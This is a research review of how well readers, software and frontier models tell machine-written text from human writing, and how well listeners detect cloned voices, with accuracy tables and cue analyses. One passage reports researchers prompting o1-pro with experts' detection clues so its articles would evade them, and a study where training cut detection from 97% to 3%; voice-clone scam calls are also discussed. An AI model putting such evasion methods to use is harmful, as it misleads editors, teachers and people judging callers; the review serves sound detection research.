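| Source of the 30 synthetic articles | Average hit rate | Lowest individual hit rate | Average false alarm rate | Majority vote's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% | 3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 87% | 4% | 100% |
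| o1-pro | 79% | 17% | 3% | 97% |
| o1-pro, "humanised" | 74% | 0% | 7% | 100% |

The majority vote missed one synthetic article and never called a genuine one synthetic. The averages are lower in the last two rounds almost entirely because of one reader, who treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author. OpenAI's o1-pro used plenty of both, and this reader missed every humanised article. The other four still detected about 92% of those on average. A majority of five can still be right when one reader is wrong, but an editor or teacher who relies on a single expert has no other readers to correct a mistake.

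GPT-4o produced the paraphrased articles by rewording its own text sentence by sentence, which can add more of the words it overuses. If anything, this made its stock vocabulary more noticeable. Readers mentioned it in 88% of their correct explanations for these articles, compared with about 70% for GPT-4o's unaltered ones.

The humanised articles were a harder test, because the researchers turned the five readers' clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that would evade someone using it. The readers cited vocabulary in 42% of correct explanations for these articles, down from 57% for ordinary o1-pro articles. But they could also recognise the model's writing from new habits, such as attaching "Dr." or "Prof." to people's names far more often than journalists do.

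### What the experienced readers noticed

Vocabulary was the most common reason the five readers gave, appearing in 53% of their explanations. Sentence structure followed at 36%, then grammar and punctuation at 25%, originality at 24%, quotations at 22% and clarity at 20%. These figures are based on the reasons readers wrote down, which may differ from what influenced their judgements.

Many of the cues concern the same features that mislead untrained readers, but the experienced readers interpret them differently.

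| Feature | Untrained readers | Experienced readers |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Any long or unusual word suggests a machine | Particular overused words, such as "testament" and "crucial", suggest a machine |
| Grammar | Many take mistakes as a sign of a machine | Flawless grammar suggests a machine |
| Tone and structure | A neutral tone suggests a machine | Lists of exactly three, "not only … but also" and vaguely optimistic endings suggest a machine |
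| Content | Family and personal experience suggest a person | Safe, humourless writing and quotations that all sound alike suggest a machine |

No reader used all of these cues. Only one noticed that the models kept giving invented people the same names, although "Emily" or "Sarah" appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another looked for quotations that no one would say aloud. The readers therefore tended to misjudge different articles, which helps explain why the vote did so much better than the average member.

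The cues also caused false alarms, because journalists also use words like "crucial". The reader who relied most on stock vocabulary had never used Claude and did worst on its articles, missing 20% of them and labelling 30% of the human-written articles in that round as machine-written.

### Lecturers, clinicians and surgeons

Knowing a subject well helps readers much less than knowing how machines write about it. Many of the readers in Ramos's review of studies from 2025 and 2026 were professionals judging texts from their own field. Fiedler and Döpke (2025) tested 63 university lecturers on passages resembling German theses. The lecturers recognised 57% of the synthetic passages and 64% of the genuine ones, a d′ of about 0.5. Franke and colleagues (2025) found that 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell machine-written mental-health advice from experts' advice. In a study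 by Jain (2026), 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly identified the author of full manuscripts of about 2,500 words 54% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) found that 17 members of medical school admissions committees were 56% accurate when judging personal statements.

The review also includes some near-perfect scores. In a study by Goodman and colleagues (2025), two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course scored 97% and 99% on personal statements. In Holyoak (2026), two poetry critics both picked out a synthetic poem, though they may have been lucky. Luck almost certainly doesn't explain the assessors' scores, but two people are too few to show how many of their colleagues could do the same.

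### Why some readers succeed

Practice may explain the five freelancers' success, but using language models often does not by itself make someone good at recognising their text. After finding one excellent reader in their pilot test, Russell and colleagues recruited ten more people who edited professionally and often used language models, but only four passed both entry tests. One of the poor readers in the first round also used language models daily, though not for writing, and Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how accurate they were. The skill probably requires both close work on many machine drafts and some aptitude.

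Selection also inflates the experienced readers' scores in the first round, because that round served as the second entry test, but it cannot explain their success in the other four rounds, which used new articles.

A more elaborate method alone does not seem to help readers much. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, sorted 390 Japanese readers by how they said they had judged a set of public comments. Some relied on a feeling, while others looked at wording, how sentences connected or broader patterns. Those who looked at broader patterns did best, but still scored close to chance. The test included only one genuine comment, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

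Longer texts give readers more clues, provided they know what to look for. The four inexperienced readers in Russell's test did no better than chance, even though the articles were several times as long as the passages in the Clark and Milička experiments. Readers with surgical expertise also did poorly on 2,500-word manuscripts.

Even experts' accuracy varies widely with genre. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 native speakers of nine languages, all of whom researched or worked with language models. Their average accuracy was 87.6%, mostly from judging pairs of texts. They scored about 99% on Chinese question-and-answer posts, but only 50.1% on Arabic tweets and 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Vietnamese news was much easier, at 80.3%. The researchers say the tweets were hard because they were short, and point out that models are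 trained on a lot of Wikipedia text. Encyclopedia articles are also supposed to be impersonal and evenly structured, so the typical features of machine writing stand out less. Many of these scores come from a single reader, so the differences between genres are rough estimates.

The models also differed. In the early experiments, they imitated human examples of the genre. GPT-3 continued from three sample texts, and Jakesch's team customised its models to write self-descriptions. Russell's team gave ordinary instructions to chat assistants, which have recognisable habits of wording and structure that recur whatever the subject. Those habits may explain why feedback helped the Czech readers but not Jakesch's, since people can learn only from signs that recur.

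One of Wang's results supports this explanation. The same Italian reader identified 100% of GPT-4o's news articles, but 88% of those from Anita, a much smaller model adapted to Italian. A less capable model can therefore be harder to recognise if it has lost the usual house style. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of machine-written fiction, cites a more extreme example from Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in which training a model to mimic human style cut AI detection rates on creative writing from 97% to 3%.

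### Texts from the models of 2026

AI models' writing styles change, so cues for recognising them can go out of date quickly. Russell's experienced readers took dashes as a sign of a human author. Em dashes later became associated with AI, and *StoryScope* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then used far fewer of them.

*Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight urologists could recognise abstracts written by newer models. The urologists read a mix of 60 abstracts, the original and three synthetic ones for each of 15 published studies. They recognised 62.4% of the genuine abstracts and 49.3% of the synthetic ones.

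| Source of the abstract | Called synthetic | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 0.1 |
| The published authors | 37.6% | – |

The d′ values are calculated from the group rates. GPT-5.5's abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as those from any other source, which may have made them sound mechanical. The urologists' confidence did not predict their accuracy, and they agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. Hack and colleagues also cite their similar study of 20 ear, nose and throat clinicians, who were right 44.7% of the time and often mistook Claude's abstracts for human work.

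Readers may still find machine-written text easier to recognise in full-length articles. In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, three experienced surgeons mistook machine-written reviews for human work in 26.7% of cases, and the reviews had serious faults in their references. This is weak evidence because the study had so few readers and texts.

These results do not show whether practised editors have kept their skill at recognising machine-written text. Hack's team did not choose the urologists for experience with machine writing, and the fixed format of abstracts hides much of an author's style. Software can still find many signs of machine writing in recent texts. *StoryScope* separated human stories from those of five models by their narrative choices, and its classifier scored 93.9 out of 100 even after editing had removed differences in style. Experienced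 readers already use some cues of this kind, such as originality, and these may stay useful for longer than a list of words common in machine writing.

### When a person and a machine share the work

Most of these tests make readers choose between human and machine, but much writing now mixes the two. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans* used five kinds of text, ranging from purely human to purely machine-written and including human texts edited by AI and texts that AI had built from bullet points. Human raters classified only 19% of the texts correctly and mistook 12 of the 30 purely human texts for a mixture.

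In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote opinion pieces about remote work with the help of the same chatbot. Some had read a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their work. Then 251 judges compared 1,999 pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". There was no right answer, because both writers had used the chatbot. The judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time.

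Tabach found no difference between the two groups in sentence structure, vocabulary variety, pronoun use or any other feature measured. Both had mostly pasted in the chatbot's text, with average overlap scores above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is an exact copy. Tabach concludes that the judges noticed something these measurements did not capture.

That is possible, but the result is less certain than it appears, because the statistical test treated all 1,999 choices as independent although they concerned only 41 pieces of writing. A few unusually convincing pieces in the warned group could have produced the whole preference, even if the warning had no effect. With so few writers, the measurements could also have missed real differences between the groups' texts.

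### Frontier models as readers

Language models have recently been worse than practised people at recognising machine-written text. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the experts' guidebook and asked it to explain its reasoning before answering, it caught 78% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 11% of the human-written ones. It caught only one of the 30 humanised articles. The experts' majority vote caught 99.3% of the machine-written articles, the same share as the best version of Pangram, a commercial detector.

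By late 2026, general-purpose models had caught up with the specialised software. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave the latest models a text and a simple instruction, without web access or examples. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o (2024) to 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. In a much larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon and the specialised detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Out of 9,687 genuine English documents, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

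The models did worse on human texts that AI had rewritten or polished. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 81% of these as having AI prose. In some of them, though, AI had changed only about 2% of the words, and it is debatable whether such texts should count as machine-written.

The models' explanations overlap with those of experienced readers. The models cited hedged claims and openly stated morals as signs of AI, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. They could also tell companies' house styles apart, and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It associated OpenAI's models with aphorisms and careful hedging, Anthropic's with quiet endings and spaces around dashes, and Google's with stacked adjectives and dramatic intensifiers.

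The comparison with people is indirect, because Russell's readers judged other texts from older models. Their majority vote made no false alarms on 150 genuine articles, but a method with a 2% false alarm rate would do the same about one time in twenty. The software's record on thousands of documents is much stronger evidence that its false alarms are rare, and their rarity matters most when a result could lead to an accusation. The software is also far cheaper. Russell's team paid each reader $2 per article, so a vote of five would cost $10,000 for 1,000 articles. Desai and colleagues put the cost of 1,000 documents at $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

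## How well do listeners tell a cloned voice from a human one?

A cloned voice may not sound human, or it may sound human but not like the person it copies. Researchers usually test these judgements separately, and mostly with voices the listeners don't know. When asked whether a voice is human, listeners have been right between 51% and about 75% of the time in recent experiments. When asked whether a clone and a genuine recording come from the same speaker, they say yes more than half the time, though less often than for two genuine recordings.

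### Does it sound human?

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used ElevenLabs' instant cloning service to copy the voices of 220 Americans from each speaker's answers to just two prompts. Each of 300 listeners then heard 40 clips, one at a time, and classified each voice as real or AI-generated. Half the clips were clones, but the listeners did not know the proportion. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which gives a d′ of about 0.7 and almost no bias towards either answer.

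Lavan and colleagues used the same company's software, and their listeners did much worse. The team had 40 human voices, a clone of each, and 40 generic synthetic voices, and ran three experiments, each with 50 British listeners.

| Voices in the experiment | Human voices called human | Clones called human | Generic voices called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generic | 81% | – | 41% |
| Human and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
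| All three kinds | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners could tell the generic voices from human ones, with a d′ of 1.30 in the first experiment. For clones, d′ was 0.10 in the second experiment and 0.13 in the third, so listeners were practically guessing. People in the second experiment had already heard every recording three times while rating it for other qualities, so lack of exposure doesn't explain this result. Lavan and colleagues report a d′ of 2.93 for the generic voices in the third experiment, but this must be an error, since their percentages imply about 0.9.

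All three experiments used the same human recordings, but the share that listeners called human fell from 81% to 62% when clones replaced the generic voices. The researchers suspect that people second-guessed themselves when every voice sounded convincing. A false alarm rate from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often people would doubt genuine callers elsewhere.

Lavan's recordings also lacked breaths and other incidental noises, which can help a real speaker sound real. Barrington and colleagues' experiment included six recordings that every listener who heard them judged correctly. All six were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". Lavan's results therefore apply best to polished speech, such as a voice-over, and may understate how well people would do with ordinary recordings.

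### Reading aloud and talking freely

How well listeners detect a cloned voice seems to depend a good deal on whether the speaker is reading aloud or being interviewed. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested 28 Spanish listeners on clips of about ten seconds from audiobooks and celebrity interviews. Each ElevenLabs clone repeated the words of a genuine clip. Listeners were right 57.5% of the time on Spanish audiobooks and 74.5% on Spanish interviews. They did worse with Japanese, which most of them did not know, scoring 52.7% on audiobooks and 57.7% on interviews.

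The researchers suggest that the irregular rhythm and melody of spontaneous speech is harder for software to imitate. That is plausible, but the audiobooks and interviews also differed in speakers and recording conditions.

The table compares these results with others for ElevenLabs voices. *Voice clones are easier to understand in noise than their human originals* (Adank and Wang, 2026) provides one of them. Its listeners heard a person and a clone say the same sentence and picked out the human 70.4% of the time, according to *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* (Dolan, 2026). Comparing two clips is easier than judging one, so this corresponds to about 65% on single clips.

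| Study | Speech | Accuracy on single clips | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, second experiment | Sentences read aloud, breaths and noise removed | 52% | 0.1 |
| Ivory and colleagues | Clips averaging 2.75 seconds | 54% | 0.2 |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish audiobooks | Read aloud | 58% | 0.4 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Mostly sentences read aloud, some free answers | 64% | 0.7 |
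| Adank and Wang | Prepared sentences, heard in pairs | 65% | 0.8 |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish interviews | Spontaneous | 75% | 1.3 |

The d′ values in the last four rows are calculated from group percentages, so they may be slightly too low. Spontaneity can't explain the whole range, because Adank and Wang's listeners did fairly well with prepared sentences. Results for ElevenLabs may not apply to other products. When Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) had listeners rate clones from three systems for naturalness and similarity, they rated ElevenLabs about as highly as human speech and the other two lower.

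Barrington and colleagues also found that people judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately. (Their table labels the effect of scripting the other way round, but a follow-up experiment supports the text.) Length had a modest effect. If they scaled the durations in the usual way, accuracy would rise from about 64% for clips that were fairly short for their collection to 68% for fairly long ones. Most of the clips were short, and the average was 5.4 seconds.

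Unscripted answers also tended to be longer, so the researchers tried to separate the effects of length and scripting with 25 new clips and 30 new listeners. Median accuracy was 56.7% on scripted clips, 76.7% on unscripted ones and 83.3% on clips that combined both. Listeners were again somewhat more accurate on longer clips, but when a statistical model included both length and scripting, neither had a clear effect of its own. The researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. This is sensible advice, but they tested only recordings, not live calls.

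Listeners may also pick up differences that they fail to use when judging whether a voice is synthetic. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording they thought were synthetic. The participants did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, yet their ratings of qualities such as mechanicalness and expressiveness differed between genuine and synthetic recordings. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* similarly reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices without improving their answers. But Lavan's listeners rated clones and human voices almost the same for realness, so ratings do not always reveal differences that people miss when they classify voices.

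### Do clones sound more human than people?

In two experiments by Lavan and colleagues, listeners called cloned voices human slightly less often than they did human voices, by four percentage points in one experiment and two in the other. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experiments tested for an effect psychologists call hyperrealism and did not find it in voices. Several research teams have found it with still faces, where people call AI-generated images human more often than photographs of real people.

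This result rules out a large hyperrealism effect for these voices, but it doesn't show that clones sounded exactly as human as the originals. The 95% interval from the second experiment is compatible with listeners calling clones human anywhere from about 12 points less often than human voices to about 3 points more often. Listeners rated some clones as more real than the people they copied and others as much less real. Each version of a voice had only one short sentence, so some of those differences could be due to the sentence or to chance.

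Before the researchers mentioned AI, listeners rated the generic voices as more trustworthy than the human ones (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100) and more dominant (58.1 against 40.4). Yet listeners later found the generic voices the easiest to identify as synthetic. Clones also sounded more dominant than human voices, but not clearly more trustworthy.

### Does it sound like the same person?

Barrington and colleagues recruited another 304 listeners for their identity test and didn't tell them that any voices were synthetic. The listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener answered "same" for 83% of pairs that combined a real recording with a clone of that speaker, 100% of pairs with two real recordings of one speaker, and 11% of pairs with real recordings of two people with similar voices.

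Longer clips made listeners more likely to say that two voices belonged to the same person, whether or not one was a clone. Hearing more speech may therefore help people realise that a voice is synthetic, but also make it sound more like the person it copies.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found clones less convincing in a much larger collection. It gathered 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures, using clips averaging 11.6 seconds. The clones came from another commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3.

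| What listeners compared with a real recording | Answered "same speaker" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different recording of the same person | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A real recording of someone else | 26% |
| A clone of someone else | 27% |

Listeners judged 41% of the clones to be a different person, but they also judged 31% of genuine recordings to be a different person. Cloning lowered the share of "same" answers by 10 points, less than half the 22-point drop from using a different recording of the person. Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) that a voice, unlike a fingerprint, varies with the speaker's emotional state and manner of speaking, and with recording conditions. A relative who hears a slightly unfamiliar voice on the phone may therefore attribute the difference to a cold or a bad line.

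The two studies' results probably differ largely because of the recordings. Barrington's volunteers each recorded all their answers through the same web application, probably with the same microphone, so two clips of one person were easy to match. Tang and Groh took their clips from different interviews and podcasts. Their pairs of different speakers also shared gender, age group and broad accent group, which may be why listeners confused them more often.

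Some of Tang and Groh's clones were far more convincing than others. Each had only about ten judgements, so chance accounts for part of the spread. With chance allowed for, roughly two-thirds of the clones would get between 41% and 77% "same" answers. Tang and Groh also blended clones of two people in different proportions. "Same" answers rose gradually, with no clear threshold, from 24% when the right person's clone made up at most a tenth of the blend to 50% when it made up more than nine-tenths.

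### Would a parent, partner or colleague do better?

People who know a voice can compare a clone with what they remember, but recognising the voice may also make them less suspicious. The few experiments on familiar voices have had conflicting results, so either effect could be stronger.

López-Jareño and colleagues asked their listeners whether they knew each Spanish celebrity's voice. Accuracy was 76.7% for voices they knew and 73.9% for the rest, which was not a significant difference. But the study collected at most 560 answers about these clips, so the true advantage could be as large as about ten points. The researchers contrast their result with a 2021 study by Wenger and colleagues, in which 200 people had about 50% accuracy on unfamiliar voices and about 80% on familiar ones. The 2021 clones used older technology, so the advantage of knowing a voice may have shrunk since then.

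In a study by Barnekow and colleagues, described by Gohsen and colleagues, participants who heard a clone of a university professor they knew recognised it as a clone in only 37% of cases. Without the false alarm rate, we cannot tell how much this reflects trust in the professor's voice and how much it reflects difficulty hearing the difference.

The 59% figure for clones in VIPBench is mostly about voices that listeners couldn't identify, even though the speakers were famous. After each pair, listeners chose the first speaker's name from four options or answered "I don't know". They chose the right name in only 22% of judgements, and some of those were probably lucky guesses.

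A friend's voice is closer to the case of a parent's or partner's. Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, recorded and cloned the voices of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated the real and cloned versions of their own voice and their friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. People who knew the speaker rated the clones the same as or lower than the recordings for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. People who knew the speaker gave higher ratings to clones that sounded more like the original.

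Familiar listeners must have noticed something in the clones that strangers missed or did not mind. But the researchers asked for impressions of the speaker, and a friend who finds a voice a little less warm than usual may not conclude that it is a machine's. In a real call, other evidence may also outweigh that impression. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes staged scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends that used a cloned familiar voice and a trusted caller's number. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive, but the study was too small to show how much of the effect came from the voice and how much from the number.

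A better test would play people genuine and cloned recordings of a partner or parent and measure both hit and false alarm rates. López-Jareño and colleagues call for research with friends and acquaintances. Until someone runs such a test with current software, results for strangers' voices are a poor guide to how well a parent would detect a clone, and there is little basis for assuming that a parent wouldn't be fooled.

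### Easier to understand than the original

Cloned voices can also be clearer than the voices they copy. Adank and Wang cloned the voices of ten speakers from different parts of England, mixed the cloned and original speech with static at four levels, and asked 80 listeners to type what they heard. Dolan reports that the listeners got 67.5% of the words right for the clones and 54.1% for the originals, with a similar advantage at every noise level.

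Listeners found cloned voices easier to understand through noise than human ones, the opposite of what Adank had expected. She and Wang got the same result when they repeated the experiment with older listeners, with Americans, and with sound filtered to imitate a cochlear implant. The clones lacked the tiny fluctuations in pitch and loudness of natural speech, which may make them easier to pick out from static, but the researchers have not established the cause. The experiments used prepared sentences and one steady kind of noise, so the advantage may be different in conversation or in a crowded room.

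For people who have lost their speech, this could make a clone of their old voice more useful than a perfect copy. It also means a noisy phone line won't necessarily make a cloned caller harder to follow. Adank and Wang did not test whether the noise would also hide signs that a voice is synthetic.

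## What do listeners listen for, and do the cues work?

Listeners mostly judge a voice by its intonation, its manner of speaking and a general feeling that it sounds human or robotic. These cues worked moderately well on the synthetic speech of a few years ago. Several now mislead people, because software can produce pauses, breaths and hesitations, and many real people speak in a flat voice.

### The reasons listeners give

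In *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024) asked 1,212 native English speakers in the United States to label clips as human or computer-generated and say what had affected each decision. Each participant wore headphones and heard 20 clips from one of three public collections. Average accuracy was 65% on WaveFake, in which a single woman reads sentences, 71% on ASVspoof 2021, which covers more than 100 synthesis methods, and 81% on FakeAVCeleb, in which one tool clones celebrities' voices.

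The researchers sorted the reasons into eight groups.

| What the listener mentioned | Share of reasons | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, pitch, emotion or cadence | 22% | Close to guessing on synthetic clips |
| Speaking style, including accent and wording | 18% | Close to guessing on synthetic clips |
| Sounded robotic | 18% | Caught many synthetic clips, with many false alarms |
| Sounded human | 17% | More misses than hits on synthetic clips |
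| Noise or recording quality | 14% | Mostly right on both kinds of clip |
| Breathing or mouth noises | 5% | More misses than hits on synthetic clips |
| Pauses and filler words | 4% | Mostly right on both kinds of clip |
| Speed | 2% | Mostly right on both kinds of clip |

"Sounded robotic" and "sounded human" mostly restate the listener's answer. Someone who writes that a synthetic clip sounded human has almost always answered "human", so the poor record of these reasons follows from how the researchers sorted the answers. Pauses and speed had a good record, but people rarely mentioned them, probably only when a clip had a striking fault. They don't help with a clip that has no such fault.

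*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) tested 529 people in English or Mandarin. The clips in each language came from one female speaker and a text-to-speech system trained on her voice. People who judged single clips recognised 73% of the synthetic ones and 68% of the genuine ones, a d′ of about 1.1, with no clear difference between the languages. Others heard both versions of a sentence and picked out the synthetic one 86% of the time. That is higher than the 78% or so expected from the single-clip results, so hearing the real voice for comparison seems to help a good deal.

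Listeners in both languages mentioned pauses, intonation, pronunciation, speed and whether the voice sounded natural. English-speaking listeners mentioned breathing more often, while Mandarin-speaking listeners more often mentioned cadence, the gaps between words and fluency. Mai and colleagues suggest that this difference reflects the languages' rhythms, since English is timed by its stresses and Mandarin by its syllables. But the study used only one woman's voice per language, so one woman may just have breathed more audibly than the other.

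Listeners gave much the same reasons for wrong answers as for right ones, so knowing that someone relied on the pauses is little help in deciding whether to trust their answer.

### Intonation, emphasis and monotone delivery

Speakers stress the words that matter to their meaning, but software that models a sentence's meaning poorly can stress the wrong ones. Software can also smooth out the peculiarities of a voice. Sun and colleagues explain that systems trained to minimise average error drift towards an average speaker, who sounds human but not like any one person.

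Newer synthetic speech can make intonation a misleading cue. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, had 22 Americans judge 16 openings of scam calls. Two men read half of them, and the commercial service Play.ht generated the other half from the same scripts. Listeners took expressive delivery as human and monotone delivery as synthetic, so they judged several genuine recordings of men speaking flatly to be AI. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight genuine ones, and d′ was about zero.

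The researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so 50% is the wrong baseline for their claim that the listeners' 37.5% accuracy was worse than guessing. The two men were also reading hesitations from a script, which may have made them sound unnatural.

Cloned speech still differs measurably from real speech in its rhythm. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* compared three Mandarin speakers with their clones and found that fluctuations in loudness at rates of about 5 to 12 times a second were slightly weaker in the clones. Listeners made little use of this or any other difference. Before training, they distinguished the better clones from the originals with a d′ of only 0.27.

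Listeners also recognise synthetic speech from some systems more easily than from others. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, found that listeners recognised about 76% of synthetic clips from the kinds of system that were easiest to detect, but only 61% to 66% from commercial systems and those built like language models.

### Pauses, pace, breathing and conversational manner

People pause to think, to breathe and to separate units of meaning, so their pauses vary in length. Speech software doesn't breathe and may just pause where there is punctuation. Han, Mitra and Billah (2024) interviewed 12 blind listeners about faults in pausing for *Uncovering Human Traits in Determining Real and Spoofed Audio*. One had noticed "overlay" spoken as two words, and another had heard speech start right after a breath, with no gap.

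Faults like these may explain why Warren's listeners did well when they mentioned pauses. Filler words such as "um" are a much weaker sign, because a forger can type them into the script. Bhatti's team added fillers, short pauses and repetitions, and listeners took these as evidence of a person thinking aloud.

Pace was no more reliable a cue in that experiment. Listeners thought a steady pace sounded robotic, but some took a sudden change of speed for a human slip and others for a software fault.

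Breathing misleads people because they treat it as proof that a speaker is human. In Warren's experiment, one listener accepted a clip as real because of audible breathing, and another said that a breath would have settled the matter, but both were wrong. Gohsen and colleagues report that listeners still associate well-timed breaths with genuine speech, although modern systems can reproduce them. Erscoi and Kinnunen describe abnormal breathing, abnormal pausing and robotic intonation as outdated cues that current systems no longer reliably produce.

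Many listeners also judge whether the speaker talks the way people do in conversation. One of Warren's participants objected that nobody says "on November twenty-two", while another thought a snarky answer had to come from a human. Such wording is evidence about who wrote the script, but it doesn't show whether a person or a machine is speaking.

### Background noise and recording quality

Synthesis can leave metallic or grainy sounds, and listeners in Warren's experiment who mentioned audio quality were mostly right. The recordings may have made synthetic speech easier to detect than it would be elsewhere. For example, FakeAVCeleb's genuine clips came from YouTube videos, so they could differ from the synthetic ones in background noise and microphone as well as in voice.

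Clean sound can also arouse suspicion. Han's blind participants tended to think that a recording with no noise or echo was fake and that one with moderate noise was real. Some of Warren's listeners treated laughter or a second voice in the background as proof of a live recording. But anyone can mix a synthetic voice with the sound of an office or a street.

Other listeners noticed a fault and explained it away. One heard distortion in a synthetic clip and decided that a human had read it "with a filter placed over top of the recording". Listeners therefore have to attribute a fault to the right cause as well as notice it.

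### Accent

Many of Warren's participants believed that computers could not convincingly imitate an accent or a speech disorder. One judged several voices to be human for this reason, but began to doubt the rule after hearing an Irish voice. Han's blind participants also tended to take European and Asian accents as human. Eleven of the 12 had set their screen readers, which read on-screen text aloud, to a north-eastern American voice.

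Sun and colleagues report that text-to-speech systems may keep a consistent accent on common words but switch to a different one on rare words. An accent that shifts is therefore a better sign of synthetic speech than the lack of an accent.

Clones can also lose part of the original accent. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. They analysed ratings from 67 native speakers of how similar each clone was to the original. With AnyVoice and MiniMax, the odds of a higher similarity rating were about 3.5 times as high for standard speakers as for accented ones. ElevenLabs showed no clear difference between the two groups, but its clones were rated less similar overall.

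Listeners found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially when the original had a heavy accent. Yang and colleagues think the systems may have weakened the accent, making the speech clearer but less like the speaker. But Dolan reports that in Adank and Wang's experiment with English speakers, listeners rated the clones' regional accents as slightly stronger than the originals'.

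Neither experiment tested whether a changed accent exposes a clone. Someone from the speaker's home region might notice the change, but Yang and colleagues excluded listeners from the accented speakers' dialect region so that familiarity would not affect the ratings.

### Listeners and software make different mistakes

Warren and colleagues trained four software detectors and compared their average performance with the majority answer of three listeners per clip. On 3,400 ASVspoof clips, listeners were right 76% of the time and the detectors 78%.

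| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three listeners | 67% | 15% | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Average of four detectors | 84% | 28% | 1.6 | −0.2 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. Listeners and detectors separated the two kinds of clip about equally well, but listeners leaned towards "human" and detectors towards "synthetic". On FakeAVCeleb, listeners did clearly better than detectors, with 86% against 74%.

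They also failed on different clips. Both were wrong on 214 of the ASVspoof clips, not many more than the 160 or so expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Listeners tended to describe the synthetic clips that only they caught as robotic or poor in quality. Combining the two could therefore have worked better than using either alone.

That case is weaker now that software has improved. The detector in Müller's study was more than 94.5% accurate in every condition. But detectors can still fail badly on unfamiliar recordings. In Mai's experiment, one detector was perfect, but another that was trained on other speech did worse than guessing.

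Combining many listeners' answers helped too. In a study by Mai and colleagues, a randomly chosen synthetic clip ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one 74% of the time for individuals without training, and 96% of the time when the team averaged everyone's answers to each clip. The differences were evidently audible, but individual listeners detected them unreliably.

### Blind and sighted listeners

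Blind people who use screen readers hear synthetic speech every day, so they might recognise it better than sighted people. Han and colleagues tested this with 30 blind and 30 sighted people. A software detector had misclassified all 96 clips used in the test.

| Kind of clip | Number of clips | Blind listeners right | Sighted listeners right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 40 | 67% | 65% |
| Text-to-speech | 8 | 91% | 84% |
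| Deepfake | 8 | 58% | 71% |
| Replayed genuine speech | 40 | 44% | 46% |

Both groups scored 59% overall, but this average gives a lot of weight to replayed speech, which is a recording of a real person played back and recorded again. Calculated from the group rates without those clips, d′ is about 1.1 for each group.

The blind listeners compared the voices with those of their screen readers. This worked for ordinary text-to-speech, but they more often mistook deepfakes with human-sounding inflection for real speech. Sighted listeners described imagining a face and asking whether its mouth could have made the sound. The researchers think these habits explain the groups' different strengths. That is plausible, but there were only eight clips of each kind of synthetic speech, so a few unusual voices could have produced much of the difference.

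Two experiments with Lithuanian speech by Melnik-Leroy and Navickas also suggest that blind and sighted listeners listen differently. *Not All Listeners Are the Same* found that acoustic cues that helped one group were useless or even confusing to the other. *Perceptual Strategies in Speech Quality Discrimination* found that blind listeners' performance held up better as distortions became harder to hear. Both experiments tested how well people notice differences in the quality of synthetic speech, so the results may not apply to telling synthetic speech from a human voice.

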